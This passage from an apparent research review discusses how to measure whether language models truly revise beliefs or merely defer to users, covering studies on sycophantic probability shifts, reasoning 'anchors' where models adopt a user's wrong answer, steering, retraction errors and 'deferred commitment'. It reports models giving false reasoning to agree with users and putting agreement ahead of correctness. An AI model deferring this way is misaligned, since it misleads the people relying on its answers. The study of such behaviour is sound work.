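| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

The extra change was statistically significant in every model, but its size varied widely. It would raise a stated probability of 50% to 76% in Llama 3.2 1B, but only to about 52% in GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Atwell and colleagues describe the user's influence as outsized, which fits the small Llama models much better than the two commercial ones.

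Even the extra change isn't purely deference, because a user who asks how a conversation will end may have taken part in it, and a participant's prediction deserves more weight than a stranger's.

BASIL also tests rationality by using the model's own stated probabilities to calculate what Bayes' rule requires. The calculation leaves out the user's opinion, so a model that reasonably treated the opinion as weak evidence could score worse than one that ignored it. The test measures how far an opinion moves a model from the calculated probability, but not whether the opinion deserved any weight.

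Atwell and colleagues show that the probabilities a model reports can shift toward the user. They do not assume that these probabilities match anything inside the model, and their results leave open whether an internal estimate shifts too.

### Agreement that develops during reasoning

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) examined the internal states of four reasoning models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) as they came to agree with a user. The questions were on school science, and the models usually answered them correctly. Over several turns, the user described a personal connection to the topic and then suggested a wrong answer.

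After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Duszenko appended "the answer is:" and compared the probabilities the model gave to the right option and the user's. In one conversation, the user had mentioned that a tsunami destroyed a grandmother's village. The right answer was about 220 times as probable as the user's until the model wrote a sentence that used the tsunami as a reason to agree with the user. The user's answer then became 11 times as probable as the right one.

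A small neural network could predict the logarithm of this ratio from the activations at the end of each sentence, explaining between 48% and 74% of the variation, depending on the model. The activations therefore contain information about how strongly the model leans toward the user's answer, as well as which answer it favours.

Duszenko also identified the sentences that contributed most to agreement by restarting the reasoning twenty times just before each sentence and twenty times just after it. A sentence counted as an anchor if the model reached the right answer at least 50 percentage points more often without it. A probe distinguished these cases with 73% to 78% accuracy at the anchor, but only 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt (guessing would give 50%).

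The Llama-based model was the only one in which most of the probe's advantage over guessing appeared during the reasoning. In the other three, the probe was already 13 to 18 percentage points better than guessing at the end of the prompt and gained about 9 to 12 more by the anchor. Duszenko concludes that the prompt does not determine agreement in any of the models, but these figures suggest that three of them were already leaning toward it before they began to reason. The rise during reasoning is consistent with both explanations, since deference could also develop gradually.

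The wording of the anchors suggests a mix of both explanations. In the Llama-based model, 41% of the anchors contained plausible but false reasoning about the question. In 22%, the model followed the user's suggestion as if it were a requirement, and in another 6% it put supporting the user ahead of being right. Duszenko proposes that the model suppresses its knowledge of the right answer when it agrees with the user, which would be a form of deference, but the experiments do not test for suppression.

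The measured ratio is a token probability, so it would move toward the user's answer whether the model changed its estimate or deferred to the user. Duszenko did not ask the models for their confidence, so the results can't show whether the models would have reported the change.

### Two models can report the same estimate and respond differently

A better sign that an estimate has changed would be a change in how the model responds to later evidence. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses, where the correct response is known exactly. If an observer starts with no preference and sees $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

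$$p=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

You can't tell from an estimate alone how much evidence supports it. For example, one head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both give an estimated probability of heads of 0.50, but one more head raises the first estimate to 0.60 and the second only to 0.51.

Li and colleagues call the number of new tosses an estimate is worth its weight, $w$. When $m$ new tosses with a share $\kappa$ of heads follow an estimate of $\pi$, the new estimate is approximately

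$$\frac{w\pi+m\kappa}{w+m}$$

An estimate based on 64 tosses should have a weight of 64, meaning that it should count as much as 64 tosses when combined with new ones. Across nine open models, the weight ranged from 20 to 53 when the prompt listed every toss and from 9 to 151 when it gave only the totals. Suppose two models both state a 75% chance of heads after 64 tosses and then see 16 more, four of them heads. The estimate should fall to 65%, but it falls to 43% with a weight of 9 and only to 70% with a weight of 151.

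In the smaller models, the stated estimate and the prediction for the next toss also responded to different evidence. When a source told Llama 3.1 8B how often the coin landed heads, its stated estimate followed the source, but the probability it gave to heads on the next toss hardly changed. A list of 64 tosses changed that probability but barely changed the stated estimate. In the larger models, a list of tosses also changed the stated estimate.

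A mismatch between what a model reports and how it behaves is not enough to show that the model is deferring to a user. The split here resembles deference because the model repeats a figure it was given without using it to make predictions, but no user was pressing it to agree.

Steering also produced a difference that would not show in a model's current answers. Li and colleagues added a direction to the activations of two 8-billion-parameter models so that they predicted heads as often as they would after seeing a particular list of coin tosses. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in one model and 24% in the other, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of a real list. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the steering effect, so the new tosses must have removed it. In a third model, with 27 billion parameters and a different architecture,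 the steering effect lasted about as well as the effect of real tosses.

The same method could be used to study persuasion, which Li and colleagues did not examine. Suppose one model switches to A because a user insists and another switches because of good evidence, and both now state 80% confidence in A. Giving both the same evidence for B would show whether their estimates are equally firm. A model that had only deferred should abandon A more easily, although the user's words would still be in its context and might still influence it.

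### When a reason is withdrawn

A model can also change its answer because it misunderstands what has changed. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open models to choose whichever of three candidates had priority, or the one with the highest score if none did. All ten models chose correctly when candidate B had priority. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority and asked again.

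When a candidate other than B had the highest score, the models correctly changed their answer 93.1% of the time. When B still had the highest score, they correctly kept it only 46.7% of the time. They could clearly compare scores, so their failure to keep B must have another cause.

One explanation is that the models treated the withdrawal as removing B from the list. A model that did this every time would choose the better of the other two, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 0% when it should stay. Qwen3-14B came close, with 100% and 17.1%, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.8% and 91.1%. When the models wrote a short explanation first, they kept B 74.5% of the time, although in some explanations they excluded the candidate who had lost priority.

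This error is neither deference to a named answer nor a reasonable response to the remaining evidence. The user never said that B was wrong. Park and colleagues did not measure confidence, but a model that had mistakenly excluded B might well report low confidence in it. Its stated confidence and token probability could then agree, both having fallen because of a misreading.

They also blocked attention to the original evidence or to the first answer, to see which one the models relied on. The results varied too much between models and tasks to settle the question.

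### Whether a later question can reveal an earlier belief

A model's report after a revision may have no connection to what it would have reported before. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) calls the mistake of assuming such a connection "deferred commitment". Shkolnikov asked two open models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When later asked which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten.

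Every run contained the same text up to that point, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have been revealing different secret choices. The differences arose only when it generated the later answer. When Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the models gave it a probability of about 99.9%, so they could keep track of a choice once one existed.

The same problem affects a model that says "I was 90% sure" after a challenge when the conversation contains no earlier figure. P(True) is also measured after the model has answered. If a model accepts a user's wrong answer and then rates it as probably false, the rating shows how the model judges the answer when asked, but not that it judged the answer false while writing it. The rating is therefore weaker evidence of deference than it first appears.

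Yet the objection has less force for factual questions than for arbitrary choices. If a model would give the same answer in every repetition, that tendency is a real property of its state before anyone asks. Researchers can measure it in a copy of the conversation, and some designs largely avoid the problem:

| Design | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| After the challenge, ask how sure the model was before | Only what the model now says about the past |
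| Ask the same confidence question in copies saved before and after the challenge | How the challenge changes what the model would report |
| Record token probabilities as the model writes its first answer | How strongly it favoured that answer at the time |
| Apply a probe to activations recorded at the end of each answer | What those activations contained before any later question |

The confidence question still adds text to the saved copies and may affect the rating. But both copies get the same text, so apart from random variation, any difference between the ratings must come from what happened between the two saves. This comparison works even if the model had no confidence rating before it was asked.

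Recording activations avoids the timing problem, since later words can't alter activations at earlier positions in the models discussed here, but it doesn't establish what a probe trained on those activations measures. To test for deference, the most useful activations to probe would be those at the end of the new answer, before the researcher asks about truth or confidence. If a probe that had been tested on revised answers already rated the user's answer as false at that point, it would be much harder to argue that a low P(True) reflected a judgement the model formed only when asked.
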